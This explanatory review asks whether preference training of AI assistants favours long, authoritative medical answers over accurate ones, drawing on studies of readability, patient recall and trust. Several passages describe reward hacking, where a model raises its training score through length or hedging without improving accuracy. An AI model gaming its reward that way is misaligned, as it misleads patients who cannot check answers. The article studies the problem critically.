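# Do preference-trained AI assistants trade medical accuracy for long, authoritative answers?

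## What is preference training, and what is the suspected trade?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models, programs that write text in reply to text, and many people now ask them about their health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. Of the adults surveyed, 34% used chatbots for some health purpose, a quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week.

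Nearly all of the health users in the Pew survey found the answers at least somewhat helpful, but people without medical training are badly placed to judge whether the answers were right. A similar problem exists in training, because companies train assistants partly on judgements of which answer is better. If the people making those judgements, or the AI systems standing in for them, favour long and confident answers, an assistant could learn to sound like an expert while becoming less accurate. This would do the most damage in health advice, because readers often can't check what they are told and may act on it anyway.

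### From predicting text to pleasing raters

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which doesn't yet make it an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model with only this training, prompted with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then went on to mention a Florida governor, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. Further training taught models like this to answer the question and stop.

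OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern for that further training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to a set of prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second language model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a numerical score. In the last stage, the assistant answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage used no human labels. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is the best-known form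 of preference training, which covers any method of adjusting a model towards answers that people or AI judges rate higher.

To get from choices to scores, the reward model relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every answer would not change these chances. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predicted chances fit the raters' choices as closely as possible, by minimising $-\log P(\text{chosen beats rejected})$ over all the pairs.

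The formula has no term for truth. The score $r$ reflects whatever led raters to prefer one answer over another, which could be its correctness or how thorough it looked. When the thorough-looking answers in the data are also the correct ones, the raters' choices alone are not enough to tell which of these qualities $r$ measures.

The signal is also fairly noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of raters they had not been trained on about 70% of the time. In a choice that bears on medicine, they put helpfulness to the user ahead of other aims during training, and asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Training still had a large effect on what raters preferred. They favored the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT over those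 of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger and almost certainly contained more knowledge. Much of that preference must have come from how the small model answered, including its readiness to follow the instruction at all.

Developers do put a brake on the last stage. The assistant's training signal is usually the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as:

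$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the assistant gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the same probability before this stage began, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the brake. The reward model was trained only on certain kinds of answers, and its scores become unreliable for answers that differ greatly from those. The brake limits how much a bias in the scores can change the assistant's answers, but doesn't remove the bias.

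Newer methods change who judges the answers or how those judgements reach the assistant. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) dropped the separate reward model in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, DPO, takes pairs of chosen and rejected answers and directly raises the probability of the chosen one relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. It still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{start}})$ as the score, so a preference for longer answers in the pairs can still reach the assistant.

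An AI judge is a language model that does the rater's job, either by picking the better of two answers or by giving one answer a mark, say from 1 to 10. It is much cheaper than a person but may have its own biases. A rubric limits the judge's discretion by giving it a list of weighted criteria, written for one particular question, to check the answer against. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to produce a training signal, called a rubric reward. In the simplest version, the reward is the weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the weight of all the criteria. They built rubrics of 7 to 20 items for about 20,000 medical prompts and trained a small open model on them. In the best version, the judge read the rubric and then gave one overall mark. The resulting model was tested on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written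 by physicians, and scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model trained on marks from an AI judge without a rubric. HealthBench's use of rubrics probably favors a model trained on them, although there were also smaller gains on multiple-choice science questions.

Companies keep most of their training recipes private, so it is hard to establish how much today's commercial assistants rely on each method. In the November 2026 version of his textbook, Lambert treats preference training as one of three parts of current practice, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code. He describes the preference part as "largely about *style*", along with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. In health, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than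 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 example answers. Their feedback becomes rubrics, which the company presents as a way of measuring progress. The company also mentions "dedicated training" for health but does not describe the reward used.

### What an accurate medical answer has to get right

A medical answer can fail a patient in several ways, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which. The answer has to be true and include anything whose absence could hurt the person asking. It has to convey the right urgency, sending someone with crushing chest pain to an emergency department but not someone with a cold. Its confidence also has to fit the evidence, which is called calibration. When a calibrated assistant sounds sure, it should nearly always be right. OpenAI uses a similar list, which includes completeness, appropriate escalation, and explaining uncertainty without overstating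 confidence.

Two standard measures of medical accuracy are precision and recall. Precision is the share of an answer's statements that are correct. Recall is the share of the content an answer should include that it does include.

Suppose a man on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Suppose also that a pharmacist thinks a good answer makes four points: he shouldn't combine the two drugs; the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding; paracetamol (acetaminophen) is usually the safer painkiller; and he should get urgent help if he has black stools or bleeding that won't stop.

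One assistant replies in two lines. It advises against ibuprofen, gives the bleeding risk as the reason and suggests paracetamol. All three statements are correct, so precision is 100%. It makes three of the four points, so recall is 75%.

Another assistant writes a page. It makes all four points and adds six more statements. Five are correct: warfarin works by interfering with vitamin K, ibuprofen can irritate the stomach, ibuprofen also makes platelets less sticky, most back pain eases within weeks, and gentle movement usually beats bed rest. The sixth says that if he does need ibuprofen, leaving four hours between the two drugs makes the combination safe, which is false because warfarin's effect lasts for days. Recall is now 100% and precision is 90%. Some studies count a statement towards precision only if it is necessary as well as correct, which would lower this answer's precision to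 40%.

It is unclear which answer is more accurate, because they contain different kinds of error. The short one leaves out the warning signs, an error of omission, while the long one makes an error of commission by stating a false four-hour rule that undoes its most important advice. Precision would count a mistake about vitamin K just as heavily. If the four-hour rule is stated as confidently as everything around it, the man has no cue to doubt it.

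A rubric can count both kinds of error against an answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that HealthBench adds points for wanted content, subtracts points for unwanted content, and divides the total by the points available for wanted content. (Reward hacking means raising the training score without improving what the score should measure.) If each of the pharmacist's four points is worth 5, and telling the man that spacing the doses makes them safe loses 5, the short answer scores 15 out of 20. The long answer earns 20 and loses 5, so it also scores 15. But if the rubric's writers didn't anticipate the four-hour mistake, and no general accuracy item catches it, the long answer gets full marks. Roughly three quarters of HealthBench's rubric items check that something is present, and fewer than a quarter check that something is absent.

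### The suspected trade

The worry about preference training in medicine is a chain of three claims:

1. Readers and raters favour long, confident answers, at least partly for the length and the confidence themselves.
2. Training on their judgements amplifies that taste, so that assistants write at greater length and with more assurance than they otherwise would.
3. Medical accuracy falls as a result.

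In the suspected chain, raters reward authoritative length, meaning length combined with a confident, expert-sounding manner. The two don't always occur together. Ouyang and colleagues' model gave a long but hedged answer when asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that nobody could predict this accurately, and discussed the size and weight of the ball, the material of the pumpkin, the velocity and the distance before saying that the pumpkin might break. The researchers had told raters to reward humility, and they suspected that the raters had therefore rewarded hedging and that the reward model had learned this preference. They did not measure this effect, but the example shows how raters' preferences could shape a model's answers.

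Each of these claims can be true without the next one being true. For example, raters may prefer long answers, but developers may correct for this, so that little of the preference reaches the assistant. Some of it does seem to get through. Lambert lists length bias among the known complications of RLHF, and Gunjal and colleagues say that reward models built on preferences tend to rely on surface features such as response length. Neither observation is about whether the answers became less accurate.

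Longer answers may even be better. Lambert compares two replies to a question about sleep. An early model's reply is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The modern-style reply has headings, lists and a slogan or two, some of which is only presentation. It also includes a suggestion to talk to a clinician if the problem is persistent or severe. The short reply leaves this out, and a doctor might consider it the most important line in either reply. A rater who prefers the second reply could be responding to the formatting, the extra advice, or both.

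InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, but it made up information less often than GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should have drawn only on a supplied text (21% of the time, against 41%). These tasks weren't medical, and the comparison reflects imitation training as well as preference training, so it can't settle how preference training affects health advice. It does show that "longer" and "less accurate" are separate claims, and that supporting the second requires checking the content, not just counting words.

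Finding both in one assistant still wouldn't prove the trade. Assistants may give longer answers to hard questions and also make more mistakes on them, so length and errors can rise together without either causing the other. Testing the "as a result" in the third claim requires comparing models that differ only in their training. Researchers could ask the same medical questions of one model before and after preference training, or of two versions of it trained on different sets of judgements.

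## How do length and reading level affect what patients understand?

A correct answer about taking ibuprofen with warfarin can still fail a patient who doesn't understand it or forgets the main point before he next needs it. Length and difficulty both affect how well patients understand and remember an answer, but they are separate properties. A page of short, plain sentences may be easier to follow than two lines of jargon, and sometimes an answer is longer because it explains what a shorter one would leave unclear.

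### What a reading grade measures

Researchers usually measure difficulty with a readability score, an estimate of the schooling a reader needs. A common one is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which Kincaid and colleagues derived for the US Navy in 1975. It uses only sentence length and word length:

$$\text{grade}=0.39\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59$$

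A grade of 6 means that a US sixth-grader, about 11 years old, should be able to follow the text. Consider a two-sentence warning: "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin. The combination can cause serious bleeding." It has 12 words, or 6 per sentence, and 23 syllables, or about 1.92 per word:

$$0.39\times 6+11.8\times 1.917-15.59\approx 9.4$$

This fairly plain warning therefore counts as ninth-grade reading. If the second sentence becomes "You could bleed badly", the text has 10 words and 16 syllables, and the grade drops to 5.2.

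That change probably does help. But seven of the remaining syllables belong to the two drug names, which the man can read on his own packets. A short word such as "stent" counts as easy even if he has never seen it. The formula also ignores meaning and word order. Changing "Do not take" to "You can take" reverses the advice without changing the grade, and shuffling the words within each sentence doesn't change it either. Nor does the grade reflect missing context, and neither version tells him what to take for his back instead. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) makes similar criticisms and cites comparisons in which changes in the score tracked people's own ratings of difficulty only weakly.

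The American Medical Association recommends writing patient materials at a sixth-grade reading level. The US Department of Health and Human Services considers text difficult if it scores below 60 on a related scale, Flesch Reading Ease, which runs from 0 to 100. Even sixth-grade text is too hard for many people. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 54% of US adults have literacy skills below that level, and that 26% of adults across the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD have similarly limited literacy.

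Chatbots often miss these targets. In *An Assessment of ChatGPT's Responses to Common Patient Questions*, Troian, Lovadina and colleagues (2025) put 16 questions about lung cancer surgery to ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, in May 2024. The answers ran from 143 to 413 words, with a median of 323. The researchers considered the language understandable to most patients, but they didn't calculate readability scores or test the answers on patients. In one published answer, about alternatives to surgery, the explanation of radiation therapy scores at about grade 12 on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, and the explanation of targeted drugs scores at about grade 13, or university level.

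Models can write more simply when asked, though not reliably. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a 2026 review of 31 studies, found that AI rewriting consistently improved readability scores but often missed the requested grade level. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written summaries of medical research with health websites that the intended readers had recently used. GPT-5.2's standard summaries differed from those websites by about four grade levels on average. Describing the reader to the model narrowed the gap only to about three and a half.

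### How much patients remember

Most research on memory for medical information concerns what doctors say aloud. Kessels's 2003 review, quoted in the HIFA forum post *Health literacy* (2023), estimated that patients immediately forget 40–80% of what they are told. The more information clinicians gave, the smaller the proportion patients recalled correctly, and almost half of what they did remember was wrong. *What factors affect patients' recall of general practitioners' advice?*, a study of visits about a single health problem, did not reproduce the 40–80% range, but it still found that a doctor who gave four instructions could be almost certain that the patient would forget one or two.

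*Patient-Reported Use of Personalized Video Recordings to Improve Neurosurgical Patient-Provider Communication* summarises Ley's early work in hospitals, in which 81.8% of patients who received two statements remembered everything, compared with 3.0% of those who received seven or more. Some decline is inevitable, because every added statement is another chance to forget something. If patients had the same independent chance of remembering each statement, the first figure would put that chance at about 90% ($\sqrt{0.818}\approx 0.904$), and about half of patients would remember all of seven statements ($0.904^7\approx 0.50$). The real figure was far lower, so individual statements seem to have become harder to remember as the number grew. However, some of these patients heard more than seven statements, and patients who needed to be told more may also have been sicker or more anxious, so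 the number of statements may not explain the whole gap.

In *Does Age Really Matter?*, Jansen, Butow and colleagues (2008) taped 260 Australian cancer patients' first consultations with an oncologist, telephoned the patients within ten days, and compared their answers with the tapes. The oncologists gave about 13 facts on average, and patients recalled about half. Patients recalled a smaller share as the number of facts grew and as consultations lengthened, although the decline slowed at the highest amounts. Older patients recalled less than younger ones only after the analysis adjusted for how much the doctor had said.

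Patients can remember a smaller share of what they are told and still remember more items. In *Does information structuring improve recall of discharge information?*, a trial of conversations with patients about to go home, patients immediately recalled an average of 10.3 statements, or 27.8% of what the doctors had said, which implies about 37 statements in total. They remembered more items than the cancer patients did, though the two studies differ too much for a strict comparison. But any particular statement had roughly a one-in-four chance of being remembered, compared with one in two for the cancer patients. A longer explanation could therefore leave the man on warfarin less safe, even if he remembers more facts, because he might forget the warning about black stools, which matters more than several facts about platelets and vitamin K.

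Readers can go back to a written answer, so they don't have to remember as much of it. People's test scores fell by up to about nine percentage points when Guidroz and colleagues stopped them from looking back at a text. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and acts on it the next day is probably somewhere between having the text to look back at and relying on memory alone.

### Extra facts and harder choices

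Even when the text stays in view, extra facts can make it harder to choose well. Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2006) tested this in three experiments with 303 working-age adults, published in full as *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (2007). In the first experiment, people chose between three hospitals. Some saw five facts about each hospital's cost and quality, while others saw nine facts, some unrelated to cost or quality. Those who saw five facts understood the important information better and were more likely to choose a higher-quality hospital.

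The other two experiments changed how the information was presented. In one, the researchers made only the more important measure easier to evaluate, and more people chose the better hospitals. In the other, they arranged the numbers so that higher always meant better, which improved both comprehension and choices. The benefits were largest for people with weak number skills.

A Dutch experiment found that the amount of information had almost no effect on comprehension. Zwijnenberg, Hendriks and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding and using comparative healthcare information*, randomly assigned people to see 3, 7, 11 or 15 facts about each of three hospitals, and 414 took part. The groups' average comprehension scores were 4.0, 3.8, 3.9 and 4.1 out of 5, respectively, and at least 97% of each group picked the best hospital. Age, education and literacy predicted comprehension much better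 than the number of facts did.

The two results are compatible because the Dutch task was easier. In that task, one hospital matched or beat the others on every measure, so a reader could ignore most of the table and still choose correctly. In the American experiment, the best hospital was also the most expensive, so participants had to weigh quality against price. The Dutch participants were also good readers, with 88% answering every literacy question correctly. Many medical decisions involve a trade-off, such as pain relief against bleeding risk, and many patients read less well than the Dutch participants.

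Highlighting key facts may be an alternative to removing others. A separate paper, also called *Less is more*, tested how people use diagrams of causes and effects to make decisions. In its first two experiments, people picked the best option more often when they saw only the information that pointed towards it. In the third, highlighting that information instead also helped. Simple information led to better decisions than no information, too.

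### Short and long consent forms

Consent forms for clinical trials are useful for studying length because researchers can describe the same trial at different lengths and test what readers learned. In *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 154 clinics in an international HIV trial to use a standard or a concise form, and tested 4,229 participants. Emanuel and colleagues randomly gave 334 US adults one of three forms describing the same stroke-prevention trial. These readers only imagined joining the trial, and they could not look back at the form during the test.

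| Trial | Form | Words | Reading grade | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grady and colleagues | Standard | 5,927 | 10.3 | 13 of 16 (median) |
| | Concise | 1,821 | 9.2 | 13 of 16 (median) |
| Emanuel and colleagues | Long | 7,080 | 10.7 | 65.7% (mean) |
| | Medium | 3,941 | 6.0 | 79.3% (mean) |
| | Short | 1,376 | 5.3 | 69.3% (mean) |

In the HIV trial, cutting more than two-thirds of the words from the form made no measurable difference to what participants understood. About four in five in each group understood that chance would decide when they started treatment. But the shorter form's wording was barely easier, and clinic staff also explained the trial in person, which may have hidden differences between the forms.

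Readers of the stroke-trial forms had no staff to explain them. They understood the medium form better than the long one by nearly 14 points, but it had fewer words, easier words, tables and a timeline, so the gain can't be credited to any one of these. Comparing the medium and short forms comes closer to testing length alone, because both use plain words and tables and their reading grades are less than one apart. The medium form did better by ten points. The short form had a fifth as many words as the long one but did not do significantly better, most likely because it left out explanations readers needed. Its readers were also the most likely to want more information about the study's procedures (14.5%, against 9.3% for the medium form and 2.9% for the long one).

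Readers were poor judges of their own understanding. Whichever form they read, between 93% and 96% felt well informed or very well informed.

Earlier trials suggest that easier wording can help when the drop in reading level is large. *Protecting Vulnerable Research Subjects in Critical Care Trials* describes one in which people retained more from a shortened form at about ninth-grade level than from a standard form at twelfth-grade level. In another, a sixth-grade form worked better than one at a sixteenth-grade level (the end of a university degree). The forms in the HIV trial differed by about one grade.

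### AI rewriting

Much of the research on AI simplification doesn't test understanding. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* pooled 38 studies with 12,922 rewritten reports, but its main outcomes were people's ratings and readability scores. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* covers two randomised experiments from 2026 in which readers felt they understood more, and it calls for objective tests of understanding. The consent-form readers show why such tests are necessary.

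Guidroz and colleagues at Google randomly assigned 4,563 adults to see original passages, versions simplified by Google's Gemini, or both. The study used 31 passages on six subjects and excluded people with a background in the subject. Readers of the original text answered 44.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 48.2% for readers of the simplified text. The gain was much larger for biomedical articles, at 14.6 percentage points. Confidence rose in more subjects than accuracy did, so in some subjects simplification made people more confident without clearly making them better informed.

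The largest gain on any question, 38 points, came from a passage about a lung disease that combines scarring with emphysema. Gemini's rewrite ran to about 115 words, up from 90, largely because it added definitions that readers seem to have needed. It explained that emphysema damages the air sacs and that fibrosis means scarring.

The same rewrite also changed a fact. The original calls the disease "increasingly recognized", while the simplified version describes it as "becoming more common". Doctors can recognise a disease more often without more people having it. A comprehension test detects such a change only if one of its questions covers it. Accuracy fell on some questions after simplification, and Guidroz and colleagues could not tell whether chance or distortion was the cause.

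Hospital letters have produced larger gains in comprehension. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (2026), which included 341 adults, the median score was 4 for those who read a letter written by GPT-4 and 2 for those who read a conventional one. Among 791 medical and nursing students, the medians were 4 and 3. The researchers divided people by whether their age was odd or even, which is probably close to random but is not true randomisation. The students' smaller gain is consistent with clear writing mostly helping people who don't already know the vocabulary.

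Chan and colleagues had 50 people without medical training read three expert-written summaries of medical research. For three other topics, the participants then asked a chatbot questions, and it wrote a summary based on what they had asked. Average comprehension scores were 9.03 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the personalised AI ones. Of the 50 participants, 27 did better with the AI summaries and 13 did worse. The cause of the gain is unclear, because everyone read the expert summaries first and the two kinds also differed in length, style and the chance to ask questions. By contrast, in an earlier evaluation by Guo and colleagues, which Chan and colleagues cite, readers understood human-written summaries better than AI-written ones, despite rating them about the same. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, ratings had almost no correlation with comprehension.

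Chan and colleagues also used an AI judge to check facts. In GPT-5.2's standard summaries, about 98% of the claims that restated the research had support in the source. The judge could verify only 64% of the claims the model added as explanation against other medical literature, and about 50% of such claims when the model wrote for a particular reader's profile. Some of the unverified claims may well be true, because the judge had only five short extracts to check them against. Still, the added explanations look much riskier than the restatements. *FactPICO* (2024) found a similar pattern in three older models. The two that wrote simpler summaries of medical evidence were less factual and added more false information.

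Simplifying health answers can introduce errors. Definitions and background can help lay readers a great deal, but a model has to go beyond its source to add them, and may get something wrong. If it leaves them out, it may omit information readers need.

### When extra length helps, and for whom

Shortening a text seems to improve understanding little if the wording stays hard, and it can make understanding worse if it removes explanations. Easier words help most when the original is far above the reader's level. Better order and emphasis can help without removing anything, although few of these experiments tested them separately from changes in wording.

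Extra length is therefore most useful when it gives readers something they need to follow the answer or act on it, such as a definition, a warning sign or the next step. It does most harm when the added facts distract from the important ones, especially if readers have to remember them all or weigh them against each other. In the warfarin example, a clause explaining that the drug slows clotting is probably worth including, but the sentences on vitamin K and platelets probably aren't.

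People with weak number skills have the most to lose from clutter, as do older patients when there is a lot to remember. People with low health literacy can also gain a lot from better design. *Addressing health literacy in patient decision aids* reviews 14 studies of single design changes, several of which improved comprehension in this group. It also describes a prostate cancer guide that raised knowledge by 2.05 points out of 10 among people with inadequate health literacy, and by 1.27 among the rest. But in the stroke-form trial, less educated readers gained no more from the medium form than others did. Chan and colleagues also found no clear differences between types of reader, though their group of 50 could easily have been too small to show them.

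A nurse and a newly diagnosed patient may need answers of different lengths to the same question. Putting the main instruction first should suit both, because the nurse can stop there and the patient will have read it before the explanation begins.

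## How do length and tone affect trust, and do readers notice errors?

A patient who has understood an answer still has to decide whether to believe it. The man on warfarin doesn't know enough pharmacology to check the claim that a four-hour gap makes ibuprofen safe. He can only judge by cues such as how much explanation he gets, how sure it sounds, how easily it reads and who seems to have written it. These cues are useful as long as they correlate with accuracy. Training on ratings could weaken that correlation, so it matters how much each cue affects readers' trust.

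### Length as a sign of strength

Psychologists studied length as a cue long before chatbots existed. *“Top 10” reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) summarises a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, in which students read either three strong arguments or nine specious ones for a new exam at their university. Students who expected the exam the following year found the three strong arguments more persuasive, while those who expected it in ten years were more persuaded by the nine specious ones. The second group had little at stake, and they seem to have relied on the number of arguments rather than their quality.

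Patients have a great deal at stake, but experiments disagree on whether involvement makes people weigh content more carefully. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found that six arguments changed involved readers' opinions more than two did, but made no such difference to uninvolved readers. A 1987 experiment, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, compared nine arguments with three and found no significant main effect. Caring about an answer also doesn't give people the knowledge to check it.

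*Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) is closer to a patient's situation because it compared readers who knew more and less about the subject. The 120 students first listed all the relevant facts and experiences they could think of. A week or two later, they received an interview transcript that made three arguments against environmental protection. The long versions averaged about 160 words per argument and the short ones about half that, with essentially the same information.

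Length had no measurable effect on students who had listed a moderate or large number. Students started at an average of about 2.2 on a 15-point scale. Those who had listed few moved further towards the speaker's view after the long version, to about 5.4, than after the short one, to 3.9. The biggest shift in the experiment, to 5.9, came when these students read long versions of the weak arguments.

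Each combination of knowledge, length and strength had only 8 to 14 students, and the test of whether length affected less knowledgeable readers more than others was not significant. Students rated the speaker as more expert when he spoke at length, but they didn't rate his arguments as more valid. Length may therefore work mainly by changing what readers think of the source.

Adding weaker material can also make an argument less persuasive. Weaver and colleagues showed 34 smokers either an official list of ten reasons to quit or just its two strongest. On a seven-point scale, smokers' inclination to quit was 5.4 after two reasons and 3.9 after ten. Weaker reasons, such as better-smelling clothes, seem to have diluted stronger ones, such as avoiding heart attacks. Yet when the researchers asked another 34 people which version they would use to persuade others, 88% picked the list of ten.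 Raters in preference training who choose between two answers may similarly favour a longer one than would work best on the reader.

Catapano's *15 reasons you should read this article!* describes another drawback of saying more. People who saw nine reasons to buy a brand of coffee, rather than three, thought the person recommending it was more expert but also more biased. The two impressions roughly cancelled out, and interest in trying the coffee did not change. Readers may be less suspicious of a chatbot, which isn't obviously selling anything, though these experiments did not test that.

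### Easy reading and confidence

Plain wording helps many patients understand an answer, but it may also make them too sure of their own judgement. Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues tested this in *When science becomes too easy*. According to The Psychologist, their participants agreed more with scientific claims after reading a popular article than after reading a digest for experts. They were also more confident that they understood the issue and less likely to feel they needed to consult an expert. The researchers think technical writing reminds readers how complicated a subject is. They suggest in Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* that simplified accounts give readers the impression of having "a fairly complete picture".

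If so, a clear answer would make the man on warfarin less likely to ring the pharmacist, which is fine if the answer is right. But popular and expert articles differ in other ways besides ease, such as how much detail they give. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* tested jargon specifically and did not reproduce the overconfidence. Avoiding jargon instead improved readers' view of the author's integrity and benevolence. Other researchers have found the overconfidence again with plain-language video summaries, so it is probably real in some settings, but it is a weak reason to keep medical answers hard to read.

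### Length and stated certainty in AI answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) is the best test of length in AI answers because it varied length and stated certainty separately. In the study, 301 US adults judged quiz answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old models. For each of 40 questions, participants read the model's answer with an explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right, so participants had many errors to notice.

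In the first experiment, participants read the explanations that the models gave by default. The researchers measured calibration by grouping answers according to the confidence people had in them, then averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{confidence}_m-\text{accuracy}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in each of ten answers, six of which are right, and 60% confident in each of another ten, five of which are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.30 and 0.10, so the calibration error is 0.20. Readers' calibration error was much larger than that of the models' internal probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers were overconfident.

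Readers also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues calculated the chance that a reader would be more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.50. Readers scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained some usable information about which answers were doubtful that was missing from the models' explanations.

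The second experiment tested nine styles of answer. In each, the model said it was not sure, somewhat sure or sure, and gave a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. Readers were most confident after long explanations and least confident after none. But longer explanations did not help them spot errors. The discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which the researchers treat as moderate evidence of no difference. Both scores are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers spread the certainty phrases evenly across the questions, so "I am sure" did not indicate whether an answer was right.

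Of these studies, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of length in AI answers, although a long explanation also contains more reasons than a short one. The result therefore applies to extra explanation of the same answer, and pure padding might have a different effect. The study also used quiz questions, with no one's health at stake.

Stated certainty also strongly affected readers' confidence, which rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure", so honest hedging could be useful. To estimate how useful, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, readers' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

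Their own quiz answers did not improve, though. Participants followed the model 82% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People can suspect that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. A patient who doubts an answer can ask a pharmacist, so an honest "I'm not sure" may be more useful in health advice than it was in the quiz.

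### Why people rate AI replies to patients highly

Much of the interest in AI replies to patients began with a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, which compared ChatGPT's and physicians' replies to 195 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where physicians answer the public. Clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies higher for quality and empathy. Those replies were also much longer, so the study could not separate the effect of length from the effects of other differences.

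Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, repeated the comparison with 1,454 members of the public and 65 of the questions. Each participant imagined being the patient, read one reply and rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers told some participants that a physician had written the reply and others that a chatbot had, regardless of who really wrote it. Average ratings of trust were as follows:

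| Real author | Told a chatbot wrote it | Told a physician wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.58 | 3.94 |
| Physician | 2.76 | 3.12 |

The chatbot's text scored 0.82 points higher regardless of who participants thought had written it. Believing the author was a physician added 0.36 points to either text. Ratings of empathy and quality followed the same pattern.

To find out what readers were responding to, Ruben and colleagues had research assistants code the replies without knowing who had written them. The biggest difference was in how rushed the replies seemed, with physicians scoring 2.42 out of 3 and the chatbot 1.11. The chatbot's replies were also more personal, structured and reassuring, and contained more biomedical information, but they used no less jargon. The physicians' language was slightly more directive, so the chatbot doesn't seem to have gained trust by being more directive.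 The researchers did not control for length, which presumably strongly affects how rushed a reply seems.

One published pair of replies shows how little these ratings reflect content. A 28-year-old with high blood pressure was worried about having a narrowed aorta and had read that people with this condition live to 35 on average if it isn't treated in infancy. In this case the physician wrote more, about 300 words to the chatbot's 260. The physician explained that the statistic came from people who never get treatment, which the chatbot did not mention. But the physician also listed high blood pressure as a complication of the condition, then told the patient that they most likely had none of the complications. The chatbot avoided a contradiction like this partly because it made few definite claims. Ruben and colleagues did not check any of the replies for accuracy.

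Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, used messages that patients had sent to clinicians at Stanford instead of forum posts. For 59 messages, they compared the clinicians' replies with those of a GPT-based AI system. Thirty volunteers, none of them the patients who had sent the messages, rated their satisfaction with the replies from 1 to 5. AI replies averaged 3.96 and clinicians' replies 3.05. The AI replies were also longer, averaging 1,471 characters compared with 254 for the clinicians' replies.

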